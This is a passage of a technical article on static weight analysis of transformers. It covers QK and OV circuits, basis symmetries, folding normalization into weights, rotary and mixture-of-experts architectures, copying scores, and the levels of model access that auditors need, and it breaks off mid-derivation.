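# Static analysis of transformer weights and the model access it requires

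## Transformer parameters and levels of model access

Static weight analysis is the study of a neural network through its parameters alone, without running the network on inputs. The parameters, or weights, are the numbers that are adjusted during training and fixed afterwards. In a transformer, the architecture behind today's large language models, almost all of them are in matrices. An analyst who has these matrices can multiply them together, decompose them and search them for large entries. Static weight analysis is part of mechanistic interpretability, the effort to reverse-engineer trained networks into algorithms that people can follow.

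Most interpretability research starts from activations, the intermediate values a network computes on a particular input. A researcher runs the model over a dataset, records the activations and looks for patterns in them. *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* (2026) compares working from weights alone to reading a program rather than observing a computation. The comparison is fairly accurate, since source code specifies what a program does on inputs nobody has tried, but does not show which inputs will arrive or which branches they will trigger.

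In *A Geometric Invariant of Attention Predicts Head Specialization from Weights Alone*, Bento (2026) defined a number, ρ, for each attention head (the component that moves information between positions in a text). It compares the part of the head's attention matrix that varies with the distance between two tokens with the part that does not. Computing ρ requires no data. Across four models of 135 million to 7 billion parameters, ρ correlated at between −0.55 and −0.74 with how strongly a head behaves as an induction head, one that finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies what followed it. If ρ is zero, the head's attention scores do not depend on distance for any input, at least over the distances that Bento sampled. Testing on a dataset could not establish this for every input. A high ρ supports a much weaker conclusion, because the scores may still not depend on distance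 in the texts the model processes. Bento describes ρ as measuring capacity and not usage, and had to run the models on repeated random sequences to measure usage.

Some methods describe a network in terms of its parameters but are not static. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun et al., 2026) splits the weight matrices of a four-layer language model into simple pieces, chosen so that only a few matter on any one input. Finding these pieces requires a set of inputs, so the method falls outside the definition of static analysis used here.

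An analyst can also be misled by multiplying the wrong weights. *Circuit Insights* (2025) compared the connections in a model's weights with those at work on a single prompt, "The team completed all". For one learned feature in layer 20, the tokens with the strongest weight connections were "Penh", "Gaulle" and "Permanente", which are unrelated to the feature's behaviour. Another feature, in layer 18, activated it, and the weights contained a very strong connection between the two features.

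### The residual stream

GPT-2 small, which OpenAI released in 2019, is a convenient example because its weights are public and its matrices are small enough for a laptop. It has 12 layers with 12 attention heads each, a width of 768, a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens (words or pieces of words) and a maximum text length of 1,024 tokens, according to *GPT-2*, a documentation page from Hugging Face, which hosts the model's files. Each head therefore has a width of 64 (768 / 12).

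For each token in the text, the model looks up a vector of 768 numbers, a column of the embedding matrix $W_E$, and adds a second vector that encodes the token's position. Each layer then computes something from the vector at every position and adds the result back. Researchers call this running sum the residual stream. After the last layer, the unembedding matrix $W_U$ turns the vector at each position into logits, one score for each token in the vocabulary, and a softmax function turns the logits into probabilities for the next token. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021), whose notation most later work has borrowed, describes the residual stream as a communication channel because all layers communicate through it and it does no processing itself. Because the stream is a sum, an analyst can follow each layer's contribution separately.

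The shortest path through the model skips every layer and goes directly from the embedding to the unembedding. Its effect is the product $W_U W_E$, a table with one entry for each pair of tokens, which can only encode how often one token follows another ("Obama" after "Barack"). GPT-2 uses the same matrix for embedding and unembedding, so $W_U = W_E^\top$. Ignoring normalization, this makes the table symmetric, so the direct path favours "Barack" after "Obama" as much as "Obama" after "Barack", and other parts of the model have to correct this.

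All formulas below treat vectors as columns and multiply them by matrices on the left, as Elhage and colleagues do. Many papers write vectors as rows, which transposes every matrix and reverses the order of every product, so their $W_V W_O$ is the transpose of $W_O W_V$ here.

| Matrix | Role | Shape in GPT-2 small |
|---|---|---|
| $W_E$ | embedding | 768 × 50,257 |
| $W_P$ | positional embedding | 768 × 1,024 |
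| $W_U$ | unembedding | 50,257 × 768 |
| $W_Q, W_K, W_V$ | query, key and value weights of one head | 64 × 768 each |
| $W_O$ | output weights of one head | 768 × 64 |
| $W_{in}$ | input weights of one MLP layer | 3,072 × 768 |
| $W_{out}$ | output weights of one MLP layer | 768 × 3,072 |

### From four matrices to two circuits

Write $x_i$ for the residual stream vector at position $i$. An attention head computes a query $q_i = W_Q x_i$, a key $k_i = W_K x_i$ and a value $v_i = W_V x_i$ at every position, each of them 64 numbers long. The attention score between position $i$ and an earlier position $j$ is the dot product of the query at $i$ with the key at $j$, divided by the square root of the head width, which is 8 for GPT-2 small:

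$$s_{ij} = \frac{q_i^\top k_j}{8} = \frac{x_i^\top W_Q^\top W_K\, x_j}{8}$$

A softmax over all positions $j$ up to and including $i$ turns the scores into attention weights $A_{ij}$, which are positive and sum to one. The head then averages the values with those weights and multiplies the average by $W_O$:

$$h_i = W_O \sum_j A_{ij} W_V x_j = \sum_j A_{ij}\,(W_O W_V)\, x_j$$

The query and key weights enter only through the product $W_Q^\top W_K$, and the value and output weights only through $W_O W_V$. Elhage and colleagues name these products:

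$$W_{QK} = W_Q^\top W_K \qquad\qquad W_{OV} = W_O W_V$$

A head's QK circuit takes two residual stream vectors and returns a score that governs how strongly one position attends to the other. Its OV circuit takes the vector at the attended position and returns what the head adds to the stream at the attending position. Separate matrices therefore determine where a head attends and what it moves. The heads in a layer also contribute separately. Software usually stacks the outputs of all 12 heads and multiplies the stack by one large matrix, but this gives the same result as multiplying each head's output by its own block of the matrix and adding the products.

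Both circuits are 768 × 768 matrices with 589,824 entries each, but their rank is at most 64 because everything passes through a vector of 64 numbers. The multiplied-out matrices are used for analysis and not for running the model, since each has six times as many entries as the pair it replaces.

### Why the separate matrices carry no meaning

Take any invertible 64 × 64 matrix $M$, and replace $W_K$ by $M W_K$ and $W_Q$ by $M^{-\top} W_Q$. Every query and every key changes, yet

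$$(M^{-\top} W_Q)^\top (M W_K) = W_Q^\top M^{-1} M W_K = W_Q^\top W_K$$

and so all the attention scores stay as they were. The simplest case is to multiply all the key weights by ten and divide all the query weights by ten. The same trick works on the other pair, with $W_V$ becoming $R W_V$ and $W_O$ becoming $W_O R^{-1}$. *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers* (2026) sets out both symmetries, and *On a group of invariances in a class of functions* (2026) draws the consequence for values: only the product of value and output weights is identifiable from what the head does. *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (2025) accordingly treats the two circuits as the canonical representation of a head.

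Training could therefore have ended with a different basis inside the head and the same behaviour, so a question such as "what does the 17th entry of this head's query vector represent?" has no answer. Each pair of matrices contains 98,304 numbers, but 4,096 of their degrees of freedom only set the basis and have no effect on the model's output. These results follow from algebra alone.

Many newer models use rotary position encoding, which rotates queries and keys by an angle that depends on their position. Bento shows that a change of basis on the QK side must then respect those rotations, which allows only a rotation and a rescaling within each two-dimensional plane. GPT-2 adds its position vectors at the start, so this restriction does not apply to it.

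$W_{QK}$ also contains slightly more information than the attention pattern. Adding the same amount to every score for one query does not change the softmax output, so two heads with different QK circuits can have identical attention patterns. For the same reason, a score of 5 for one query token cannot be meaningfully compared with a score of 3 for another.

The entries of $W_{QK}$ and $W_{OV}$ are themselves hard to interpret one by one, because the residual stream has no natural axes either. Elhage and colleagues point out that one could rotate the stream, along with every matrix that touches it, and leave the model's behaviour as it was. Tokens do have a fixed basis, since each is one item in a list. Multiplying outwards to the vocabulary gives the expanded circuits

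$$W_E^\top W_{QK} W_E \qquad\text{and}\qquad W_U W_{OV} W_E$$

whose rows and columns are tokens. The price is size: each has about 2.5 billion entries in GPT-2 small, for each of 144 heads. Summary statistics such as the copying score, which condenses the eigenvalues of an OV circuit into one number, exist largely because nobody can read tables that large.

### MLP layers

After the attention heads, each layer of the model has an MLP (multilayer perceptron), which processes every position separately. It computes

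$$m(x) = W_{out}\,\mathrm{GELU}(W_{in}\, x)$$

where GELU is a smooth function that passes large positive numbers almost unchanged and squashes large negative ones to nearly zero. Modular's *Step 01*, part of a tutorial on rebuilding GPT-2, gives the default inner width as four times the model's width, which makes 3,072 neurons per layer. Each neuron has a row of $W_{in}$, the direction in the residual stream that excites it, and a column of $W_{out}$, the direction it adds when active.

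GELU acts on one neuron at a time, so mixing the neurons with an arbitrary invertible matrix would change what the layer computes. Individual neurons are therefore meaningful to study, unlike the 64 individual entries of a query vector. GELU also prevents an analyst from collapsing the layer into the single matrix $W_{out} W_{in}$. This is a serious obstacle because an MLP layer in GPT-2 small has about 4.7 million weights, compared with 2.4 million in the 12 attention heads of the same block. Elhage and colleagues left MLPs out of most of their 2021 analysis and called the omission a major weakness.

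### Frozen attention patterns

Attention is nonlinear as well, because the softmax depends on the text. Elhage and colleagues deal with this through a thought experiment. Run the model once and record every attention weight $A_{ij}$. Then run it again with the recorded weights forced into place. In a model with one layer of heads and no MLP, the logits at position $i$ are now

$$W_U W_E\, t_i + \sum_h \sum_j A^h_{ij}\; W_U W_{OV}^h W_E\; t_j$$

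where $t_j$ is a vector with a one in the place of the token at position $j$ and zeros elsewhere. (Positional vectors and biases, which GPT-2 has, contribute further terms of the same kind.) With the $A^h_{ij}$ fixed, the whole expression is linear in the tokens. Deeper attention-only models stay linear too. They gain terms in which a later head passes on what an earlier one moved, and the matrix for such a term contains the product of the two OV circuits. Normalization layers, which rescale the residual stream before each layer uses it, add a proviso: the analyst has to freeze their scaling factors along with the attention weights.

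This justifies reading an OV circuit from weights alone. The entry of $W_U W_{OV} W_E$ in the row for token $b$ and the column for token $a$ is the amount by which the head would raise the logit of $b$ if it gave all its attention to $a$, ignoring that rescaling and the effects of later layers. This condition limits the method, because changing one token in a real text also changes the attention weights. The frozen model is therefore exact for the text that produced those attention weights and only a guide for others. The QK circuit can provide some of the missing information about attention, but in later layers it acts on a residual stream that earlier heads and MLPs have altered.

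Anthropic met the same limit in its work on activations. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, describe graphs that trace how the company's Claude 3.5 Haiku model arrives at an answer and that depend on frozen attention patterns. Given a text that mentions "Aunt Sally" and later breaks off at "Aunt", the model continues with "Sally". The graph showed a strong link from the earlier "Sally" to the answer, but not why the model attended to that word. They report that this omission made the graphs useless for many prompts. They therefore broke the attention scores down through $W_{QK}$ into pairs of learned features, one at each position, which requires both the weights and a run of the model.

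### Four levels of access

Anyone can download GPT-2, but only the developer has the weights of the most capable models, and outside evaluators often work with prompts and replies alone. Policy papers divide access into black-box, grey-box and white-box, but not all of them define these categories the same way. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) includes the weights in white-box access. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) also refers to full access, but its list of white-box methods consists of activations, gradients, logits, fine-tuning with a custom objective and the safety classifiers around the model. An evaluator with everything on that list could still be unable to compute a single $W_{OV}$ directly. The following division is more useful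 for static analysis.

| Level | What a researcher can do | Example with GPT-2 small |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Outputs only | Send prompts and see the text or token probabilities that come back | Compare the probabilities of two continuations |
| 2. Reading activations | Also record internal values during a run | Save the 768 numbers of the residual stream at each position |
| 3. Changing activations or taking gradients | Also overwrite internal values during a run, or compute how sensitive the output is to them | Switch off one head and see how the prediction moves |
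| 4. Holding the weights | Read, copy and multiply the parameter matrices | Compute $W_{OV}$ for all 144 heads without a prompt |

Fine-tuning and what Casper and colleagues call de facto white-box access do not fit neatly on this scale. Fine-tuning lets an outsider change the weights without seeing them. De facto white-box access lets an auditor run arbitrary procedures on a system indirectly, but not copy its parameters.

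Every calculation on weights described so far assumes level 4 access, which requires the developer to hand over the model. If a developer will not do that, two alternatives might work. The developer could offer an activation API, a remote interface that returns internal values and may let users change them. This provides level 2 or 3 access, so researchers would have to recover from many runs what they could otherwise read directly from the matrices. Alternatively, the developer could run the analysis on its own servers and send outside researchers only the results.

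## Preparing the weight matrices

A checkpoint is the set of files in which a developer publishes a model's parameters. Its layout suits fast computation, so it doesn't store a separate $W_{QK}$ or $W_{OV}$ for each head. In the GPT-2 checkpoint that Hugging Face distributes, one 768 × 2,304 array per layer holds the query, key and value weights of all 12 heads side by side, laid out for row vectors. An analyst cuts this array into 36 blocks of 64 columns and transposes each block to get one head's $W_Q$, $W_K$ or $W_V$. The output weights come from another array in much the same way. These matrices are correct but still misleading, because the model normalizes the residual stream before every multiplication and adds biases after it.

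### Folding normalization into the weights

GPT-2 small applies layer normalization 25 times: before each of its 12 attention layers and 12 MLP layers, and once before the unembedding. Each time it subtracts the mean of the vector's 768 entries, divides by their standard deviation $\sigma(x)$, multiplies each entry by a learned gain and adds a learned bias. Write $\gamma$ for the gains, $\beta$ for the biases and $\mathbf{1}$ for the vector of ones. Then

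$$\mathrm{LN}(x) = \frac{1}{\sigma(x)}\,\mathrm{diag}(\gamma)\,P\,x + \beta, \qquad P = I - \tfrac{1}{768}\mathbf{1}\mathbf{1}^\top$$

Subtracting the mean amounts to multiplying by the fixed matrix $P$, as Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024) show in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*. Everything except the division is therefore the same for every input. If a matrix $W$ with bias $b$ reads the normalized vector, the result is

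$$W\,\mathrm{LN}(x) + b = \frac{1}{\sigma(x)}\,\tilde W x + \tilde b, \qquad \tilde W = W\,\mathrm{diag}(\gamma)\,P, \quad \tilde b = b + W\beta$$

Folding replaces $W$ with $\tilde W$ and $b$ with $\tilde b$, then sets the gains to one and the biases to zero. The model computes the same function as before, but the matrix entries change. If the gain is 0.1 on one coordinate and 1 on another, the raw matrix overstates the first coordinate tenfold relative to the second.

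Every folded reading matrix contains $P$, so no layer can read the part of the residual stream that lies along $\mathbf{1}$. The analyst can also remove that part from every matrix that writes to the stream, a step called centring, by replacing $W_O$ with $P W_O$ and doing the same for $W_{out}$, $W_E$ and $W_P$. Centring leaves the model's predictions unchanged, but norms and cosines no longer include weight components that have no effect downstream. Wang (2026), in *The Communication Map of a Transformer*, folded and centred the weights of seven models before scoring the connections between their components. *From Weights to Concepts* (2026) describes the same preparation for the attention heads of CLIP, a model that matches images with text.

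The last normalization folds into $W_U$. The folded $W_U$ is no longer the transpose of $W_E$, so the analyst has to store both. The analyst can also subtract from each column of $W_U$ its mean over the vocabulary. This changes the logits but not the log-probabilities, according to the documentation of the *transformer_lens.weight_processing module* in TransformerLens, an open-source library for inspecting transformers. Subtracting the mean prevents the analyst from attaching meaning to a component that only raises every logit by the same amount.

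Biases inside the attention heads need separate treatment. Attention weights sum to one, so a value bias adds the same vector, $W_O \tilde b_V$, at every position whatever the text says. The library's own derivation, *further comments*, sums these vectors over the heads and moves the total into the layer's output bias, which leaves the OV circuit as a pure matrix. On the query and key side, multiplying out the score gives

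$$8\,s_{ij} = \frac{x_i^\top \tilde W_Q^\top \tilde W_K x_j}{\sigma(x_i)\,\sigma(x_j)} + \frac{\tilde b_Q^\top \tilde W_K x_j}{\sigma(x_j)} + (\text{terms without } j)$$

The key bias appears only in terms without $j$, and these terms cancel in the softmax, so the analyst can drop it. The query bias has to stay because it makes a head favour certain tokens regardless of the query. TransformerLens stores both biases as the weights of an added 769th coordinate that always equals one.

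### The division that remains

No fixed matrix can reproduce the division by $\sigma(x)$, because doubling $x$ leaves the normalized vector unchanged. In an OV circuit, the division rescales what the head takes from a position without changing its direction, so the order of the entries within a column of the expanded matrix stays correct. In a QK circuit, $\sigma(x_j)$ varies between the attended positions, so a position with a smaller $\sigma$ can get a higher attention score than one with a larger entry in the matrix. Wang notes that each additional step in a path through the layers adds another unknown factor, and Elhage and colleagues warn that this makes paths through different sets of layers hard to compare.

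The divisor $\sigma$ can be handled exactly in the first layer. Elhage and colleagues normalized every embedding vector in advance, which works for their models because position information never enters the residual stream. GPT-2 adds position embeddings to the stream, so $\sigma$ depends on both token and position. Storing one number for each of the about 51 million combinations takes roughly 200 MB. No such table is possible for later layers, where most researchers treat $\sigma$ as a constant. *further comments* considers this acceptable for most questions but advises caution when the circuit under study supplies a large fraction of the stream's norm, because the circuit's output then changes $\sigma$.

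A more drastic remedy is to change the model. *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (2025) describes replacing each normalization layer with a linear map close to the original and fine-tuning on a small fraction of the training data. The resulting GPT-2 models, up to the largest, GPT-2 XL, have a prediction loss comparable to the originals, and their weights are public. These weights can be analyzed without accounting for an unknown divisor. But fine-tuning changes the weights, so a finding about them needs to be checked before it is applied to OpenAI's original GPT-2.

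Most newer open models use RMSNorm, which divides by the root mean square of the entries and usually has no mean subtraction or biases. The gain folds as before, but $P$ must not be applied, because centring the writing matrices would delete a direction that the model's layers use. TransformerLens therefore requires users to switch centring off for RMSNorm.

### What newer architectures change

The table lists the relevant design choices for five open-weight models from 2024 and 2025. Later models from the same developers can differ, but the configuration file that comes with each checkpoint specifies the choices for that model.

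| Model | Query-key normalization | Keys and values | MLP layers | Released weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B (2024) | no | 32 query heads share 8 sets | ordinary | 16-bit |
| DeepSeek-V3 (2024) | on compressed vectors | latent attention, 128 heads | 256 experts, 8 active, plus 1 always active | mostly 8-bit |
| Gemma 3 27B (2025) | yes | 32 query heads share 16 sets | ordinary | 16-bit |
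| Qwen3-235B-A22B (2025) | yes | 64 query heads share 4 sets | 128 experts, 8 active | 16-bit |
| gpt-oss-120b (2025) | no | 64 query heads share 8 sets | 128 experts, 4 active | 4-bit experts |

All five use rotary position embeddings, which complicate the reading of attention more than anything else in the table. The rotation acts on pairs of numbers within each query and key, by an angle proportional to the token's position. Wendler (2025), in *Notes on rotary positional embeddings (RoPE)*, writes the rotation out as a matrix $R_m$ with 2 × 2 blocks along its diagonal. When the model takes the dot product of a query at position $i$ with a key at position $j$, the two rotations combine into one that depends only on the distance:

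$$(R_i q)^\top (R_j k) = q^\top R_{j-i}\, k, \qquad\text{so}\qquad W_{QK}(j-i) = W_Q^\top R_{j-i} W_K$$

With rotary embeddings, a head has a different QK matrix for each distance between query and key. A model of GPT-2 small's size would have 1,024 of them per head and about 147,000 in total. Each is exact, apart from the normalization factors. At distance $m$, the embedding rotates each pair of dimensions by an angle $m\theta$, which equals $\cos(m\theta)$ times the identity plus $\sin(m\theta)$ times a quarter turn. A head of width 64 has 32 pairs, so its QK matrix at any distance is a weighted sum of the same 64 fixed matrices, each of rank two or less.

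RoPE also rotates different pairs of dimensions at very different speeds. With the usual base of 10,000 and a head width of 64, the fastest pair completes a turn about every six tokens, while the slowest turns by less than 8 degrees over 1,024 tokens. $W_Q^\top W_K$, the matrix for distance zero, is therefore a good approximation at other distances for the slow pairs but a poor one for the fast pairs. Key biases also no longer cancel in the softmax, because the rotation makes their contribution depend on the key's position $j$. *Handling Bias and RoPE in QK Attention with a Unified Geometric View* proposes a way to keep one fixed matrix despite the rotation and the biases. The OV circuit is unaffected because the model does not rotate values.

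Rotary models also lack the matrix $W_P$, which shows how GPT-2 represents position. To get a similar matrix for the Pythia models, a rotary family from the research group EleutherAI, Wang ran each model on 32 sequences of random tokens and averaged the residual stream at each position. This goes beyond static analysis because it requires running the models.

Query-key normalization divides each query and key by its own root mean square after the multiplication by $W_Q$ or $W_K$. The gains fold into the product $W_{QK}$, and the earlier division by the norm of $x$ cancels, but the attention scores are now divided by $\mathrm{rms}(W_Q x_i)$ and $\mathrm{rms}(W_K x_j)$. The matrix $W_{QK}$ is exact up to these two divisors. Because they depend on $W_Q$ and $W_K$ separately, two heads with the same $W_{QK}$ can have different attention patterns.

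In grouped-query attention, several query heads share one set of key and value weights. The decomposition into circuits stays exact, and each query head still has one QK and one OV circuit, formed by combining its $W_Q$ with the shared $W_K$ and its $W_O$ with the shared $W_V$. In Llama 3.1 8B, four heads share each set. Their OV circuits all read from the same 128-dimensional subspace of the residual stream, so similarities between these circuits are partly due to the architecture and are weak evidence that training gave them similar functions.

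Latent attention, which DeepSeek introduced in 2024, compresses the residual stream vector into a short vector that all heads of a layer share. In DeepSeek-V3, a matrix $D$ maps 7,168 numbers to 512, and each head expands these into its own keys and values. If head $h$ uses the matrices $K_h$ and $V_h$ for this expansion, its key weights are $K_h D$ and its OV circuit is $W_O V_h D$. The model also normalizes the compressed vector, which adds one more divisor. This design has an advantage over plain rotary attention for analysis, because DeepSeek rotates only a separate set of 64 numbers in each query and key. The attention score therefore splits into a content term with one fixed matrix and a position term with one matrix for each distance.

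A mixture-of-experts layer replaces a single MLP with many, called experts, and a small router picks a few of them for each token. The attention circuits are unchanged. Each expert's matrices are as readable as those of an ordinary MLP, but there are far more of them. DeepSeek-V3 has nearly 15,000 experts, compared with 12 MLP layers in GPT-2 small. The weights do not determine which experts will process a given token, but the router is a matrix with one row per expert, so an analyst can see which directions in the stream favour which expert.

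Quantized checkpoints store weights as low-precision numbers with a scale for each block. Multiplying each number by its block's scale gives an ordinary matrix. If the developer released only the quantized version, this matrix contains the model's actual weights, although a system that also rounds activations during a run will produce slightly different results than these weights imply. If someone else quantized a 16-bit release, the matrix matches the quantized copy exactly but only approximates the original weights. In either case, the analyst should fold in 32-bit precision, because the folded values generally do not fit the low-precision grid.

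### Low-rank arithmetic

In 32-bit form, the 2.5 billion entries of one GPT-2 head's expanded OV circuit take up 10 GB, and all 144 heads would need about 1.5 TB. The head itself contributes only the 98,304 numbers in $W_O$ and $W_V$. Elhage and colleagues recommend never multiplying such a chain out and instead splitting it at its narrowest point, which here is the head's width of 64:

$$W_U W_O W_V W_E = AB, \qquad A = W_U W_O \;\,(50{,}257 \times 64), \quad B = W_V W_E \;\,(64 \times 50{,}257)$$

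Together $A$ and $B$ have 6.4 million entries and fit in 26 MB. Each entry of the large table is the dot product of a row of $A$ and a column of $B$.

Many summary statistics do not require the large table either. For any two matrices of matching shapes, $AB$ and $BA$ have the same trace and the same nonzero eigenvalues. The eigenvalues of the 50,257 × 50,257 matrix are therefore those of the 64 × 64 matrix $BA = W_V W_E W_U W_O$, plus zeros. The middle product $W_E W_U$ is the same for every head, so a laptop can compute it once and then quickly obtain the eigenvalues for all 144 heads.

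This shortcut fails for the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of the squared entries. Let $A$ be the column $(1, 0)$ and $B$ the row $(1, 1)$:

$$AB = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad BA = (1)$$

Both have the single nonzero eigenvalue 1, but the norm of $AB$ is $\sqrt 2 \approx 1.41$ and the norm of $BA$ is 1. The correct shortcut for norms is

$$\|AB\|_F^2 = \mathrm{tr}\big((A^\top A)(B B^\top)\big)$$

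which also uses only 64 × 64 matrices and gives $1 \times 2 = 2$ in the example. Wang used identities of this kind to compute composition scores, which rest on such norms, for every pair of heads. On Pythia-6.9B the multiplied-out matrices would have filled 137 GB, more than four times the memory of his graphics card. The factored calculation took 14 seconds and gave the same numbers.

For *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage and colleagues wrote a library that speeds up calculations on low-rank products by moving matrices from one end of a chain to the other. The library did this for traces and eigenvalues, where it is valid, but also for Frobenius norms, where it is not. One diagram used those norms to show how strongly each second-layer head in a two-layer model reads the output of each first-layer head. For keys, the intended quantity was $\|W_Q'^\top W_K' W_O W_V\|_F$,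 where primes mark the later head, but the library returned the norm of a reordered chain such as $W_K' W_O W_V W_Q'^\top$.

The wrong number measured how far a later head's queries draw on the subspace into which the earlier head moves information. An induction head should have this relationship with the head that supplies it with the previous token, so the diagram showed that connection very clearly and suppressed most others. The original text said that the model had significant composition only through keys, and only with one first-layer head. In the corrected diagram, that connection is as important as before, but two of the induction heads also rely on another head, which attends to the last several tokens. The published account of induction heads still holds, but the model's wiring is less sparse than the original text claimed. The error was easy to miss because it strengthened the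 expected result. Multiplying out the 768 × 768 matrices for one pair of heads and comparing the norms would have exposed it.

### Checking the prepared matrices

A transposed matrix can be hard to detect. $W_{OV}$ is square, so its transpose has the same shape, and it also has the same trace, eigenvalues and Frobenius norm. A copying score computed from a transposed OV circuit would therefore look normal. To detect the error, the analyst has to compare individual entries, or multiply the matrix by a random vector and compare the result with the head's output. Wang's code checks each $W_{QK}$ and $W_{OV}$ against the TransformerLens version as it loads a model, which catches a transposed matrix before analysis begins.

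An analyst can test the folding by running the original and folded models on a few texts and comparing their log-probabilities. Logits are unsuitable because centring the unembedding shifts them. A mismatch means that something went wrong, but an unfolded model would also pass, so the analyst should also confirm that all gains equal one and that each row of a folded reading matrix and each column of $W_O$ sum to zero. For RMSNorm models, only the condition on gains applies. TransformerLens' *TransformerBridge Compatibility Mode* describes a setting that skips all weight processing, so that users can tell whether a failed test is due to the loading code or the folding.

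Changes between software versions can also cause errors. *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* (Yamagiwa, Takase and Shimodaira, 2026) records that TransformerLens 2.16.1, from June 2025, folded and centred weights by default. The new loader in version 3.0, from April 2026, keeps the raw weights unless the user runs a separate command to process them. Someone who moves an old script to the new loader without adding that command gets different matrices from the same checkpoint and no error message. The TransformerLens developers warn that raw weights give wrong answers when a researcher traces a logit back to the components that produced it.

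Some models need extra steps. Gemma multiplies its embeddings by the square root of the model's width, and TransformerLens' loading code, *architecture_adapter.py*, has a separate stage for such adjustments before folding. Mixture-of-experts models are sensitive to rounding because a tiny change can make the router pick a different expert. TransformerLens' *Special Cases* reports that in half-precision tests on Mixtral, the logits deviated from the original model's with a standard deviation of about 0.002, and it suggests skipping the preprocessing to reduce such errors. Static analysis needs the preprocessing, so a reasonable compromise is to keep two copies of the model, one with the raw weights for running it and a folded 32-bit one for analysis.

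## Reading what one attention head attends to and writes

A head's OV circuit is easier to read than its QK circuit because the OV circuit affects the logits linearly when attention is held fixed. Each column of the expanded matrix $W_U W_{OV} W_E$ gives the effect of attending to one token on every logit, so an analyst can sort a column to find the tokens whose logits increase or decrease most.

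Elhage and colleagues read one-layer models without MLPs in this way. Most heads raised the attended token and, less strongly, similar tokens. Some entries make sense only if you know how the tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, treats spaces. "Ralph" with a space before it is the single token " Ralph", but at the start of a paragraph it is split into "R" and "alph". Some heads attend from "R" back to an earlier " Ralph" and raise "alph", which is still a form of copying even though the two tokens differ.

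The diagonal of the expanded matrix contains each token's effect on its own logit, so a head that copies should have mostly positive diagonal entries. A stricter test is how often a token raises its own logit more than any other token's. Elhage and colleagues also consider a looser test, in which the token's own logit only has to be among the few it raises most, because variants of the token with a capital letter or a leading space may rank higher.

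### Eigenvalues and the copying score

An analyst comparing the 144 heads in GPT-2 small wants one number per head. An eigenvector of a head's expanded OV circuit $M$ is a weighted combination of tokens $v$ for which $Mv = \lambda v$. If $\lambda$ is positive, attending to that combination raises the logits of the same combination. For example, the eigenvector might have positive entries for plural words and negative entries for singular ones, so that attending to plural words raises the logits of plural words and lowers those of singular words. A random matrix has about as many positive as negative eigenvalues, and many complex ones, so a head's eigenvalues are unlikely to be nearly all positive by chance.

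The copying score condenses this into a ratio. *An induction head in disguise*, a post on the forum LessWrong, defines it as the sum of the eigenvalues' real parts divided by the sum of their magnitudes:

$$c = \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{64} \mathrm{Re}\,\lambda_i}{\sum_{i=1}^{64} |\lambda_i|}$$

The score is 1 if all nonzero eigenvalues are positive real numbers, −1 if all are negative, and near 0 for a random matrix. In the post's small model, one of 24 heads stood out with a score of 0.615. The complex eigenvalues of a real matrix come in pairs whose imaginary parts cancel, so the numerator equals the trace of $M$, the sum of its diagonal entries. The share of eigenvalues that are positive is a different statistic. For eigenvalues of 10, −1 and −1, that share is one third while $c$ is 8/12, or 0.67, so a published score is hard to interpret without its formula.

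Judging by their eigenvalues, Elhage and colleagues found that 10 of the 12 heads in a one-layer model were copying to a significant extent, which agreed with their reading of the expanded weights. They regard positive eigenvalues as strong evidence of copying but not as proof. A model with two tokens is enough to show why:

$$M = \begin{pmatrix} 4 & 5 \\ -1 & -1 \end{pmatrix}$$

The matrix has trace 3 and determinant 1, so its eigenvalues solve $\lambda^2 - 3\lambda + 1 = 0$ and equal 2.62 and 0.38. Both are positive, so the copying score is exactly 1. Yet when a head with this circuit attends to the second token, it lowers that token's logit by 1 and raises the other token's logit by 5. This happens because the eigenvectors, $(1, -0.28)$ and $(1, -0.72)$, are only about 20 degrees apart, and the second token's vector is 2.24 times the difference between them. The matrix stretches one eigenvector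 nearly seven times as much as the other, which changes the direction of that difference. Positive eigenvalues guarantee that the diagonal entries have a positive average, here $(4 - 1)/2 = 1.5$, but individual entries can still be negative. Checking each diagonal entry reveals the problem and takes little compute.

Heads can also copy properties that many tokens share. In slightly larger models, Elhage and colleagues often saw heads that copy a mixture of gender, number and tense from nearby words, which helps the model choose pronouns and verb forms. They also found heads with large negative eigenvalues that mostly attend to the current token, and suggest that these heads may delete information from the residual stream. A head with a similar OV circuit would do something quite different if it attended to earlier words, so the analyst also needs the QK circuit.

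### Token scores and positions

In the expanded QK circuit $W_E^\top W_{QK} W_E$, each row corresponds to a query token and each column to a token it might attend to. *The self hating attention head*, a post on the Alignment Forum, describes a GPT-2 head whose scores in this matrix are high between related words but low on the diagonal, so a colour attends to other colours but not to itself.

Scores are comparable only within a row, which holds the scores for one query token. Suppose a text offers three positions to attend to. One query token gives them scores of 5, 4 and 4, and another gives them 3, −3 and −3. The softmax turns the 5 into an attention weight of 0.58 and the 3 into 0.995, so a search for the largest scores in the whole table would rank these two in the wrong order. Elhage and colleagues know of no clearly right way to normalize the rows.

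The token table also omits position. In a model that adds position vectors to the stream, multiplying $W_{QK}$ by $W_P$ on both sides gives a table of scores between positions. A few heads in the one-layer models are mainly positional, including one that attends to the current or the previous token whatever the words are. Elhage and colleagues explain that a fixed matrix can do this if position vectors consist of sine and cosine waves, because moving one position along the text then amounts to a rotation, which $W_{QK}$ can contain.

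GPT-2 learns its position vectors, so their form is an empirical question. Kamoda, Heinzerling and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models*, answered it for the first layer of GPT-2 small. At that point the stream is just the sum of a token vector $e$ and a position vector $p$, so the attention score splits exactly into six terms. In the notation used here, with folded weights and $b = \tilde W_K^\top \tilde b_Q$,

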